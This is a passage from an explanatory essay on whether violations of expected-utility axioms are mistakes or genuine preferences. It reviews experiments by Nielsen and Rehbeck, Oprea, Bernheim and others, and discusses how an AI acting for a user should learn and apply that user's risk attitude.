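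Savage had a stake in the axiom, so we can't infer from his example how many other people would agree. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes the early attempts to find out. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon spent about half an hour discussing the axioms with each of a group of business executives. Most of their choices fitted the axioms either from the start or after the discussion, but later researchers worried that he had talked the executives into conforming.

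In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a hypothetical Allais problem, showed each of them a written argument for the opposite choice, and asked them to choose again. Few changed their minds, and most still violated expected utility. In a second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before choosing. They rated the argument against the independence axiom as more convincing, yet most of them obeyed the axiom in the Allais problem. People's ratings of an argument may therefore be a poor predictor of their choices.

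A sample of 29 people with no money at stake is weak evidence, but the result has held up. Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test in 2024 and 2025 with larger samples and modern methods. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that violations of independence again persisted after people read Savage's argument.

### Letting people choose their own rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted people to judge their choices by rules they had picked themselves, not by an argument from the experimenter. They define a mistake as a violation that a person would give up after understanding the axiom and its implications for their choices. The 110 participants in their main experiment, most of them students, went through three stages.

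In the first, participants saw 18 rules, with coloured circles standing for gambles they had not yet seen. The independence rule, for example, would extend a person's choice between two gambles to mixtures of each with a third. For each rule, participants decided whether to have it determine such a choice or to choose for themselves, and either decision could determine their payment. Six rules were standard axioms, six were controls that reversed them, and six were meaningless rules that made the connection between an axiom and its reversal less obvious.

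In the second stage, participants chose between gambles that earlier experimenters had found likely to produce violations. In the third, they saw each conflict between a rule they had picked and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

People picked the standard axioms about 85% of the time and the control rules about 10% of the time. They picked independence 83% of the time and its control rule 14% of the time. But 75% of those who picked independence later violated it at least once. Across all six axioms, people who had picked an axiom were no less likely to violate it than people who hadn't.

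The table shows how they dealt with the conflicts. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that someone who picks an option from a set of three should still pick it when one of the others is removed. Branch independence, the part of independence that the Allais choices violate, means that changing an outcome two gambles share should not change the choice between them. Some rows do not add up to 100% because a few people did something else.

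| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Reversed independence | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the axioms are often mistakes. Across all six axioms, people who resolved a conflict between an axiom and their choices usually did so in favour of the axiom. For independence, however, the most common response was to leave the conflict unresolved.

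The control rule also gives a rough idea of how many people change their choices for reasons unrelated to a rule's merits, such as confusion or a wish to cooperate. If that share is 24%, only about 10 of the 34 percentage points for independence reflect the axiom's appeal. This estimate is crude because only 29 conflicts involved the reversed rule. The result was even less favourable to the axiom in a follow-up with 500 people online, who changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts and to fit its reversal in 31%.

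The online participants also took a cognitive reflection test, made up of questions with tempting wrong answers. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it (36% against 17%), while those with above-average scores did each about equally often (27% and 30%). If violations were mistakes that careful thinking corrects, we might have expected the more reflective group to favor the axiom more often.

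### One axiom at a time

Bayle and colleagues reran Nielsen and Rehbeck's analysis and got the same numbers. They then changed the statistics, because the original tests treated one person's choices as if they came from different people and gave more weight to axioms with more questions. They also analyzed each axiom separately. People still preferred every standard axiom to its reversal. But only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives were people reliably more willing to change their choices to fit the standard axiom than to fit its reversal. For independence there was no reliable difference, either in the laboratory or online.

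For some of the other axioms, there is too little data to show much either way. The simplest axiom says that someone who chooses one gamble over another should always do so. Only 5% of participants had picked the reversed version of it, which leaves very few people for comparison. Branch independence had only one question, and the original statistical method does find a difference there. The finding for independence is more secure because the online experiment provided hundreds of conflicts.

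Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 451 people online. It tested only the irrelevant alternatives axiom, where they thought the original result was most likely to hold. The result held, though the effect was smaller. On average, people corrected 21% of their violations of the axiom and 7% of their violations of its reversal. The experiment therefore supports the method but provides no new evidence about the certainty effect.

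### Giving people a reason to break the rule

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design had made the axioms look too attractive. A sensible rule may seem more appealing next to a nonsensical one, and coloured circles give no hint of why anyone would want to break it. They therefore left out the control rules and used gambles in which a violation could protect people from regret. One pair looked like this:

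| Option | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both options have a 20% chance of paying €30, but the first has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only 38%. The first option therefore dominates the second. But if the draw lands in the last column, someone who took the first option gets nothing and knows they could have had €30. A person who wants to avoid this has a reason to take the second. Herweg and colleagues wanted such reasons to be available because people can hardly be expected to defend a violation without one.

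They also let all 237 participants in the main experiment revise everything, including people who had not picked a rule and people whose choices already obeyed it. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and changing their choices to fit it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. About a quarter of all cases fell into one of these two groups, and about 70% of those were intentional.

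Herweg and colleagues tested dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a rule that two gambles with the same prizes and probabilities should be treated alike. They did not test the full independence axiom, so their results do not cover the common ratio effect. Branch independence matters most for the Allais choices. It was the least popular of the four rules, picked by only 40% of participants at the start, and 91% of the violations of it that could be clearly classified were intentional.

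But some violations counted as intentional may not have involved much thought. Someone who never understood the axiom, did not pick it and then left their choices unchanged would count as violating it on purpose. In only 29% of the intentional cases, the person had first picked the axiom and later dropped it. When Herweg and colleagues counted only people who had picked the axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share for branch independence fell from 91% to 63%, and the remaining imbalance could have been due to chance. Neither way of counting is neutral, because Nielsen and Rehbeck's excludes the people most likely to reject an axiom, while Herweg and colleagues' includes people who may not have understood it.

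Regret mattered less than the design might suggest. Another 112 people saw the same gambles in a plain list that did not show which prizes occurred together, so they could not tell what they would have won with the other option. Nobody in this group violated dominance, which the list made easy to see, but 87% of the clearly classifiable violations of branch independence were still intentional.

### Breaking independence into smaller steps

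Benjamin and colleagues broke the independence axiom down into six simpler principles, because people may not be able to judge the axiom as a whole. Each principle requires people to make the same choice under two descriptions of a decision. In one pair, the first description is a two-stage gamble and the second is a single draw with the same overall probabilities.

Benjamin and colleagues had 596 university students make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. When a student chose differently under two descriptions, they showed the student both choices and asked whether the situations differed enough to justify this. The student could change either choice, swap both or keep both. The students never saw a statement of the principle.

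Of these students, 237 repeated the procedure two to four weeks later. Their rate of inconsistent choices fell from 22% at the start of the first visit to 8% at the end of the second. They revised 46% of their inconsistent pairs, but only 2% of the consistent pairs that the researchers included as a check. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that most of the original violations were mistakes.

The one exception was the principle that options a person has already given up should not affect later choices. Some students chose differently between two investments depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe one. The inconsistency rate for this principle was 14% both before and after reconsideration. Machina has defended similar behaviour, in which people let past risks affect their later choices. But about as many students became more cautious as became bolder, so no single attitude such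 as regret explains the pattern.

The students' explanations make the other results harder to interpret. When they revised a choice, 46% said they had made a mistake the first time, but 38% said answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the principle, arguing that thinking about the choices had helped people understand their preferences. Infante and colleagues, who doubt that people have hidden consistent preferences, could reply that the second group had formed a new preference during the experiment.

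There is some evidence that the students were moving towards a settled view. Their initial choices matched across the two visits 68% of the time, and their reconsidered choices matched 72% of the time. The increase is statistically clear but small, and more than a quarter of the reconsidered choices still differed between visits.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from treating the axioms as a group. People readily correct violations of transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, but they treat the independence axiom differently, and an average over several axioms can hide this. Benjamin and colleagues' result is the most favourable to the independence axiom, but their students accepted most of its steps one at a time and never had to say whether they accepted what those steps together imply.

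It is also hard to tell whether people reject independence or don't understand it. The axiom concerns mixtures of gambles, which many people find difficult. Bayle and colleagues say that violations of independence are best understood as a rejection of the axiom, but also that people may fail to recognise these violations because the reasoning is complex. The two explanations have opposite implications for a learner, and Nielsen and Rehbeck's data fit the second slightly better. If people rejected independence, they should have dropped the rule when they saw the conflict, but only 16% did, while 47% kept both the rule and the choices that broke it.

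Other evidence suggests that misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the violations. Benjamin and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people were trained and tested on three rules, including independence and one based on Allais's own argument. Among those who understood all three, the largest group made the Allais choices.

Researchers who explain an axiom more fully put more pressure on people to agree with it. When researchers let people revise their choices without mentioning any inconsistency, people tend to move towards expected utility, but those who don't may never have noticed the conflict. A long discussion with an expert makes the conflict clear but may also make it awkward to disagree. Benjamin and colleagues tried to find a middle way by showing students their two choices side by side. They also checked whether students changed pairs of choices that were already consistent,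 but this does not rule out pressure, because a student who wanted to please the researchers would have had no reason to change those pairs.

Slovic and Tversky instead had each person read an argument against the choices they had just made. If someone keeps their choices under this pressure, that is more informative than if they had never been challenged. But people can also keep their choices because they are tired. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment where people had to pay $1 to overrule a rule, they left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved but 65% of their last.

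### What a learner could conclude from asking its user

Suppose a learner shows the example person their two common ratio choices, the sure $3,000 and the 20% chance of $4,000. The learner explains why the two choices violate independence and asks whether the person wants to change anything.

If the person changes one of the choices, it matters which one. Someone who follows Savage keeps the sure $3,000, which the corrected adviser would have overruled, and switches to the 25% chance of $3,000 in the other choice. Asking the person can therefore prevent a learner from correcting the wrong choice, even when it has correctly inferred that the person would want a correction.

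The learner can't assume that the new answer is what the person wanted all along. It might reflect a wish to agree with the AI, or a preference that the question created. The learner could present Allais's reasoning alongside Savage's, and sometimes ask about choices that don't conflict. It could also ask again a few weeks later. The students in Benjamin and colleagues' study had lost some, but not all, of their gain in consistency by their second visit.

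If the person keeps both choices, the learner needs to know why. Someone who can explain the conflict in their own words and still wants the sure $3,000 gives good evidence of a considered preference, while someone who glances at the screen and moves on gives very little. When Benjamin and colleagues asked students why they had left an inconsistency in place, 57% said that the two situations were different enough to justify it, and 25% said that some of the options were equally good to them. A learner should respect the first answer, but can pick either option after the second. If the person gives no reason, the learner will need other evidence, such as signs of error that do not depend on anyone endorsing an axiom.

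One answer also doesn't settle how the person wants the learner to handle all other gambles. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants often approved of a rule in general but kept a choice that broke it, and they may have wanted an exception. The person might accept Savage's argument for a few thousand dollars but reject it for their life savings. A learner should therefore apply the answer first to gambles of a similar size and kind, and ask again before relying on it when much more is at stake.

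## Can an outside observer tell a mistake from a preference?

An observer can look for signs of a mistake by giving people a task that resembles a gamble but has a right answer. If their errors on this task follow the same pattern as their departures from expected utility with real gambles, the same mistake may explain both.

### Gambles with the risk removed

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked 184 people online to put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 10 boxes contained $25 and the other 90 were empty. In half of the tasks the set was a lottery, where Oprea would open one box at random and pay what was inside, giving a 10% chance of $25. In the other half it was a "mirror" of the lottery, where he would open all the boxes and pay one hundredth of the total, which is $2.50 for certain. Since a mirror involves no risk, people's attitudes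 to risk give them no reason to value this one at anything other than $2.50.

People nevertheless overvalued mirrors that paid a small share of the $25 and undervalued mirrors that paid a large share. They also overestimated small shares of a loss and underestimated large ones. Prospect theory attributes this pattern in lotteries to probability weighting, but by Oprea's measure it was 97% as strong in mirrors. Apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns more strongly in lotteries also tended to show them more strongly in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of participants showed the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors, whereas everyone should have if the patterns came purely from attitudes to risk.

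Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake caused by complexity, meaning the effort of working out what an option is worth. Arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main difficulty, because using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. He suggests that many people make a rough guess instead of thinking the problem through. Their valuations of lotteries are therefore unlikely to reveal their real preferences about risk reliably, though he doesn't claim that they have none.

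The example person values an 80% chance of $4,000 at $2,270. The mirror of this gamble pays its expected value, $3,200, for certain. If the person would also accept $2,270 for the mirror, a learner would have good reason to suspect that the person struggles to value such options, and that their low valuation of the gamble does not come purely from a dislike of risk.

### Confusion and careless answers

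Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in 2025, and Simonsohn summarised their case on the blog Data Colada. Before the tasks, participants had answered multiple-choice questions about how lotteries and mirrors pay, and 75% had got at least one wrong. Among the other 25%, the median valuation of each mirror was at or near what it paid, while the median valuations of lotteries followed prospect theory. Across the whole sample, 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

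Some participants probably thought that the mirrors were lotteries. Others may have answered carelessly, which can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Someone who picks values at random between $0 and $25 will average $12.50, which is $10 too high for a 10% share of $25 and $10 too low for a 90% share. The same person will make the same errors with lotteries, so careless answers can also produce a correlation between errors on mirrors and errors on lotteries.

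When people choose between two options, random answers instead push the results towards an even split. In Wu's experiment of this kind, people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones in lotteries, as prospect theory predicts, but not in mirrors. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between lotteries, so the evidence from choices is also mixed.

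Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects that the critics' result depends on using medians. Among participants who answered every comprehension question correctly, the mean valuations of mirrors still departed from the correct values in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between lotteries and mirrors was about as strong as before. He also argues that the questions were meant to teach participants the rules. They had to correct each wrong answer before moving on, and error rates on the relevant mirror questions fell by more than half between the first and the last.

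The mean and the median are compatible because most of the people who made no comprehension errors valued mirrors correctly, and the rest tended to err in one direction. But the direction of their errors is weak evidence of any particular way of thinking, because the scale leaves more room for error on one side. For a mirror that pays $2.50, nine-tenths of the possible answers between $0 and $25 are too high.

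Oprea accepts that careless answers can have this effect, and counts drifting towards the middle as one of the shortcuts he set out to study. Simonsohn calls it measurement error. Either way, a learner that fits a weighting function to such answers will mistake carelessness for an attitude to risk. It is harder to tell how much of the probability weighting in other studies also comes from carelessness. The high rate of incoherent answers in Oprea's experiment suggests that the experiment overstates this share.

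### An irrational preference is still a preference

Wakker, who helped develop the method for correcting a patient's answers, accepts Oprea's basic finding. But in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025), he argues that the mirrors support probability weighting instead of refuting it. Kahneman and Tversky never presented probability weighting as rational, and wrote in 1979 that such departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". They also based their theory on general features of perception, such as the way people judge brightness or temperature by comparison, so they would have expected similar patterns in riskless tasks.

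Part of the disagreement is about the word "preference". Oprea uses it only for what should count towards a person's welfare, whereas economists commonly use it for whatever a person's choices reveal. In the second sense, a preference can be irrational. A learner that followed Wakker would therefore correct for probability weighting and treat mirrors as new evidence that the weighting is a mistake.

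That evidence applies only to people who make the same errors when they know there is no risk. If someone values the mirror at $3,200 and the gamble at $2,270, a general difficulty with averaging doesn't explain the gap. Wakker himself says the problems Banki and colleagues found call for more careful experiments.

### Three tests and three verdicts

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, ran such experiments with over 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information, knew exactly what the person wants and could always work out the best option would choose differently. They avoid the word "mistake" because a shortcut may be sensible for someone who wants to save effort, even if an adviser could do better.

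In the main experiment, 999 people each made 20 choices. In the basic risky task, they chose between a sure amount and a bag of coloured tickets that gave them a 10% to 90% chance of $30. The sure amount was equally likely to be $1 above or $1 below the bag's average payoff, so someone who cared only about the average would take it half the time. Taking it more often is the small-stakes risk aversion behind Rabin's problem. Other tasks tested for the common ratio effect by dividing both options' chances of winning by five. Each task also had a riskless version in which every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, and people had to work out at least one of the amounts from a formula such as 0.8 × $30.

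The experiment compared three ways of detecting improvable choices. The first was to ask people to fill in a table with the chance and value of each ticket, and to distrust choices where the table was wrong. The second was to ask people how confident they were in each choice, from 0 to 100, and to distrust choices with low scores. The third was to check whether the same pattern appeared in the riskless tasks, where it could only be an error.

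The table below gives the share of people who took the safer option at the original chances, and how many percentage points that share fell when the chances were divided by five.

| Choices | Took the safer option | Common ratio effect |
|---|---|---|
| Risky, table correct | 75% | 15 points |
| Risky, table wrong | 67% | 8 points |
| Risky, confidence 50 or above | 78% | 19 points |
| Risky, confidence below 50 | 43% | −15 points |
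| Riskless | 64% | 14 points |

People who understood the options showed both patterns more strongly, so the first test gives no reason to blame misunderstanding for either. The confidence scores suggest that people err when they don't show the patterns, while the riskless tasks suggest that the patterns themselves are errors. A learner that relied on confidence would therefore distrust many choices of the gamble, and one that relied on riskless tasks would distrust choices of the sure amount.

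### What people mean by low confidence

To find out why people lacked confidence, Bernheim and colleagues asked another 600 participants to rate eight possible reasons. Four imply that a better choice may have been available: not understanding the options, misapplying one's own standard, not thinking hard enough about one's aims, and relying on a shortcut. The other four don't: not knowing what the chosen option will pay, having several reasonable views of what one wants, not knowing how an outcome will feel, and finding the options almost equally good.

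In risky tasks, people gave their highest rating to a reason that implies a possible error for 22% of the choices they explained, and to a reason that does not for 87%. The percentages total more than 100% because of ties. The most common reason, rated highest for half of the choices, was not knowing what the chosen option would pay. It was more common among people who had taken the gamble, which helps explain why low confidence went with risk-taking. In riskless tasks, reasons that imply a possible error received the highest rating for 52% of choices. Low confidence is therefore a better sign of error in tasks known to have a right answer than in tasks where an observer is trying to find out whether one exists.

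The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber, who have used a similar measure in their own research, dispute part of this. In *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* (2026), they repeated the exercise with 206 people and added a question for those who said they couldn't know what they would get. Where this was the top reason, people said in 74% of answers that not knowing the payoff made it hard to tell which option they preferred, and in the other 26% only that they didn't know how much money they would get. So most people seem to have understood the confidence question.

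Enke and Graeber agree, however, that low confidence doesn't reliably reveal mistakes. Someone may be unsure how averse to risk they are and still make the best choice they can given that uncertainty. Enke and Graeber describe such choices as a response to imperfect information about oneself, which they regard as a middle ground between a mistake and an unusual preference. This kind of doubt gives a learner reason to be less certain of its estimate of the person's risk aversion, but not to conclude that the person should have chosen the other option.

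### What remains when people know there is no risk

The riskless tasks have a different weakness, because people can mistake them for gambles. The figures for riskless tasks in the table above come from participants who filled in their tables only after making all their choices. Other participants filled in a table before each choice, and both patterns became much weaker in the riskless tasks but not in the risky ones. In 12% of these riskless tasks, participants wrongly described at least one option as risky in their table. In those tasks, 71% took the "safer" option and the common ratio effect was 23 points, compared with 53% and 4 points in the rest.

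Bernheim and colleagues also ran a version with 1,200 people that was closer to Oprea's design. The risky and riskless tasks looked the same, but people would receive the value of a single ticket in the risky tasks and the total value of all the tickets divided by 100 in the riskless ones. Half the participants also saw a prominent reminder that the riskless tasks involved no risk. The table shows the results for each person's first set of tasks, alongside those from the main experiment.

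| Participants | Risky: safer option | Risky: common ratio effect | Riskless: "safer" option | Riskless: common ratio effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables after all choices | 76% | 17 points | 64% | 14 points |
| Tables before each choice | 74% | 15 points | 55% | 6 points |
| Closer to Oprea, with reminder | 76% | 10 points | 53% | 2 points |
| Closer to Oprea, no comprehension errors | 81% | 16 points | 49% | 0 points |

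The last row is the strongest evidence against treating these two patterns as general calculation errors. People who answered every comprehension question correctly showed both patterns clearly under risk but neither without it.

This evidence also bears on Oprea's argument that comprehension errors mostly reflect low effort. If low effort produced the patterns, people who made such errors should show the patterns more strongly in risky tasks too, but here they showed them slightly less. In Oprea's data, people who made more comprehension errors departed further from average payoffs in both lotteries and mirrors. The difference in format may explain the conflict, since careless answers exaggerate the patterns when people state valuations and dilute them when people choose between two options.

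Even people who understood the riskless tasks sometimes chose the smaller amount. In a follow-up, 375 people calculated the amounts correctly more than 90% of the time, but in 9% of cases chose the option worth less by their own calculation. Some of these choices seem to have come from caution about their arithmetic, because people were more willing to choose the larger amount when they could read it off the screen. Someone who doubts their arithmetic faces a kind of risk, so their caution in a riskless task doesn't show that caution about a real gamble is an error.

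None of this proves that the risky choices were sound. When Bernheim and colleagues checked the first test against the riskless tasks, people who had filled in their tables correctly made about a quarter of the choices of a smaller amount. The test probably misses more errors with real gambles, where people can misunderstand more than the chances and prizes. It also can't detect when someone understands everything but considers only some of the options.

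Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could show that someone who understands the consequences of a choice and acts accordingly has the wrong aims. In their example of sugary drinks, an observer can show that a person doesn't know the health risks. But if the person knows the risks and still thinks the drink is worth it, the observer has no further fact to show that the choice is a mistake. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's point that an observer cannot use behaviour alone to separate what people want from how they plan.

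### Which choices a learner should discount

Bernheim and colleagues consider it worse to label a sound choice improvable than to miss an improvable one. Their reason is that an analyst infers what a person values from the choices that no test has flagged. If one test misses an error, another may catch it, but if a test wrongly flags a sound choice, the analyst discards evidence of what the person wants. They add that anyone who uses such a label to overrule a free choice should have strong proof.

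Suppose a learner that assumes expected utility sees the example person take the sure $3,000 and, in a separate choice, the 20% chance of $4,000. If the learner wrongly discards the first choice as a mistake, it will infer from the second that it should choose the 80% chance of $4,000 for them, and it will have lost the only observation that counted against doing so.

Dropping choices made with low confidence would cause a bias of this kind. In the main experiment, it would raise the share of people taking the sure amount from 76% to 78%, and the common ratio effect from 17 points to 19. The bias is small because few choices were made with such low confidence. It could be much larger for someone who feels unsure whenever they gamble, because the learner would discard most of their gambles and infer that they rarely take risks.

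A learner could instead ask why the person is unsure. If the person doesn't understand the options, the learner can explain them and ask again. If the person can't know how the gamble will turn out, the learner should keep the choice as evidence. If the options seem almost equally good to the person, that is useful information about how much the person values each one.

Checking whether the person understands the options is the most defensible of the three tests. Someone who mistakes an 80% chance for a 50% chance has not revealed how they feel about an 80% chance. But even a clear misunderstanding doesn't show that the person chose wrongly. In the riskless tasks, people who filled in a table incorrectly still chose the larger amount 65% of the time. The learner should therefore give the choice less weight, or ask again after explaining, instead of assuming the person wanted the other option.

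A learner can test an individual with riskless versions of gambles if it first checks that the person knows there is no risk. Someone who knows that $3,200 is guaranteed but values it at $2,270 probably has trouble valuing things in that format, so the learner should use simple choices before estimating a weighting function. If the person values the $3,200 correctly, the learner can rule out that difficulty, though the person may still not have thought carefully about the gamble.

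Tolerating missed errors is harder to justify when the learner has no other test, because an error that someone makes every time will look like an attitude to risk. The learner can reduce this danger by describing the options in different ways and checking the person's understanding each time, which may reveal a misunderstanding caused by one description.

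## Whose attitude to risk should govern when an AI chooses for someone?

Suppose the example person passes every check. They know what an 80% chance is, they value the riskless $3,200 correctly, and they still want the sure $3,000 after hearing both Savage's and Allais's reasoning. A learner can then be fairly confident that the caution is their own. It still has to decide whether to act on that caution, because the AI may put other people at risk or make the same kind of choice for thousands of users, and its developers may have to answer for the results.

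### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two roles an AI could have. A proxy represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk, as an executor tries to act as the dead person would have wished. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to get good results, and its developers set its attitude to risk or limit the range of attitudes it can have. Users control the attitude to risk by choosing which tool to use.

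Retirement funds already let savers choose how much risk to take. In one broker's illustration, which Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The conservative portfolio's largest loss along the way would have been 14%, and the aggressive one's 44%. A saver can choose between these without knowing anything about weighting functions. The broker also limits the choice by offering no portfolio that is all stocks or all bonds.

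The proxy role suits an assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in the user's name, because other people will treat its actions as the user's own. For other tasks, the choice depends partly on why a person's attitude to risk matters. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine an adviser who stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a very risky bet and wins, leaving the client slightly richer than a safe investment would have. The client has lost nothing if their caution is only a strategy for getting money, but the adviser has wronged them if they also care about not being exposed to such risks.

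Clatterbuck and colleagues think the strategy interpretation favours tools, since a tool might have a better strategy. But this argument needs a standard for judging strategies, and Buchak, who shares the strategy interpretation, denies that rationality singles out one strategy. If a tool takes the 80% chance of $4,000 for the person in the example, that person has a 20% chance of getting nothing, and the tool's developers can't defend the choice by saying its strategy was plainly superior. They have a better defence if the person faces many such gambles.

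Copying a user's attitude to risk can also endanger other people. If a user dreads being late, their self-driving car might go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit to give them the best chance of arriving on time. The user's caution about lateness would then put everyone else on the road at risk. Developers could therefore let an AI follow its user only within limits, or start it with a default attitude that the user can partly adjust. Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards tools, because limits protect users, the public and developers from reckless choices, and because they doubt that the available evidence about individuals is good enough for a faithful copy.

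### Which evidence to trust

A proxy could learn a user's attitude from answers about hypothetical gambles, from what the user has done, or from how the user describes themselves. Economists have mostly used gambles, but Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on hypothetical ones. In a 2002 experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people were more averse to risk when they played for real money than for imaginary money, and raising the stakes made them more cautious only when the money was real. Different methods also identify different people as the most cautious, so an AI couldn't correct the answers by adding the same amount of caution for everyone.

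Records of behaviour have the advantage of capturing real choices, often of the same kind as those the AI will make. A trading app, for instance, records what its user bought and at what price, but not which alternatives the user considered. An AI may therefore infer that someone rejected a risky fund they had never noticed. It may also read too much into a handful of trades.

A general question about risk is a better guide than people's accounts of particular past decisions, which suffer from poor memory and a wish to look good. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked roughly 22,000 Germans how willing they were to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the answers predicted how people behaved in experiments with real money. When the researchers asked separately about driving, health, money, careers and leisure, the answers had correlations of about 0.5. A single underlying factor accounted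 for only about 60% of the variation, so someone who drives fast may still keep all their savings in the bank.

Clatterbuck and colleagues propose starting with this question and sorting users into five groups, each with a ready-made AI. For an international flight, the most cautious group would get to the airport six hours early, the middle group three hours early and the boldest group one hour early. The AI would then adjust to what the user does and says, but only within one domain, so that what it learns about flights doesn't affect how it invests. After a bad result, it could tell the user that the result had a 20% chance and ask whether they still want it to make decisions like that. Asking this is better than asking whether they liked the result, because a good decision can turn out badly.

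The proposal is sensible for flights, but a single score fits the example person poorly. They pay about twice the average payoff for a 5% chance of $4,000 and well under the average for an 80% chance, so any single position on a scale from cautious to bold would be wrong about one of these. A score of 3 out of 10 also doesn't determine whether to take $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000. Developers have to decide which choices a score implies, so the resulting attitude to risk is partly theirs. A learner could start with the score and then offer the person a few realistic choices in the domain where it will act, with real consequences where possible.

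### One decision or a policy

Even a perfect measure of the user's attitude to risk would not settle whether the AI should adopt it. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that what an AI should do depends on whether it stands in for the individual who would otherwise have made the choice, such as a driver, or for the designers and regulators who decide how thousands of copies will behave.

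In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send a team either to an accident where it will certainly save one person or to one where it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma considers that neither irrational nor immoral. But if a designer has to settle 100 such choices at once, with independent results, always choosing the certain rescue looks much too cautious. It saves 100 people, whereas always taking the chance saves 150 on average, with a probability below 0.5% of saving fewer than 100.

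The other example is a self-driving car approaching someone who is stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. A driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200, with only about a 0.7% chance that changing lanes kills more than 250.

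Thoma concludes that an AI standing in for individuals should sometimes be risk-averse, perhaps through a setting that each user controls, while one standing in for designers should be risk-neutral. Users and designers can't avoid this choice by agreeing to share responsibility, because they first need to know whether they are discussing one rescue or the whole policy. If designers copy individual caution, they knowingly accept more deaths in total. If they don't, a user may have to live with knowing that a car or rescue service saved nobody when it could have saved someone for certain. Companies and governments would also be making decisions that they used to leave to individuals.

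The conflict disappears when a common policy benefits every user. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), which summarises the argument for general readers, gives the example of driving styles that are safest for everybody when self-driving cars interact. Thoma's two cases are different because one rescue centre's or car's choices don't affect the others' results. A cautious user gains nothing from everyone else's risk neutrality, so mutual benefit is not a reason for that user to accept it.

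The people in danger do have a reason to favor neutrality, even in a single choice. Suppose one person is trapped at the first accident and three at the second. Someone who didn't know which of the four they would be has a 25% chance of rescue if the team goes to the first accident and a 37.5% chance if it goes to the second. Since they either live or die, anyone who wants to live prefers the higher chance, whatever their attitude to risk. In the driving example, someone equally likely to be the pedestrian or either passenger is likewise safer if the car changes lanes. The case for neutrality is therefore strong when an AI distributes a danger among strangers, but it doesn't automatically extend to an AI that manages a user's own money.

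### A thousand gambles, for one person or for a thousand

The example person would choose a sure $3,000 over a single 80% chance of $4,000, but would choose 1,000 independent gambles like it over a sure $3 million, because together they are almost certain to pay more. A proxy should therefore take the $3,000 when there is only one choice, and gamble every time when there are 1,000. It applies the same attitude to risk in both cases, but the 1,000 gambles taken together carry hardly any risk.

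Suppose that 1,000 different users, all with the example person's preferences, face the gamble once each. An AI that always gambles pays out about $3.2 million in total, and its developers can truthfully report that the average user gained $200. But each user receives only their own outcome, which is $4,000 for about 800 of them and nothing for about 200. Before the draw, every user faces the gamble they would have turned down, which they value at $730 less than the $3,000.

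| Who faces the gambles | What each person receives | What the person would want |
|---|---|---|
| One person, once | $4,000 or nothing | The sure $3,000 |
| One person, 1,000 times | About $3.2 million | The gambles |
| 1,000 people, once each | $4,000 or nothing | The sure $3,000 |
| 1,000 people who share the winnings | About $3,200 | The gambles |

The last row shows how the users could benefit from being a large group. If they agree beforehand to share the winnings equally, each is almost certain to get more than $3,000. By the example person's weights, such a share is worth about $3,190, so even these cautious users would tell the AI to gamble. They have to agree beforehand because each of the 800 winners gives up about $800. Without an agreement, developers who choose the gambles raise the average payoff by exposing people to the bad outcome they wanted protection from.

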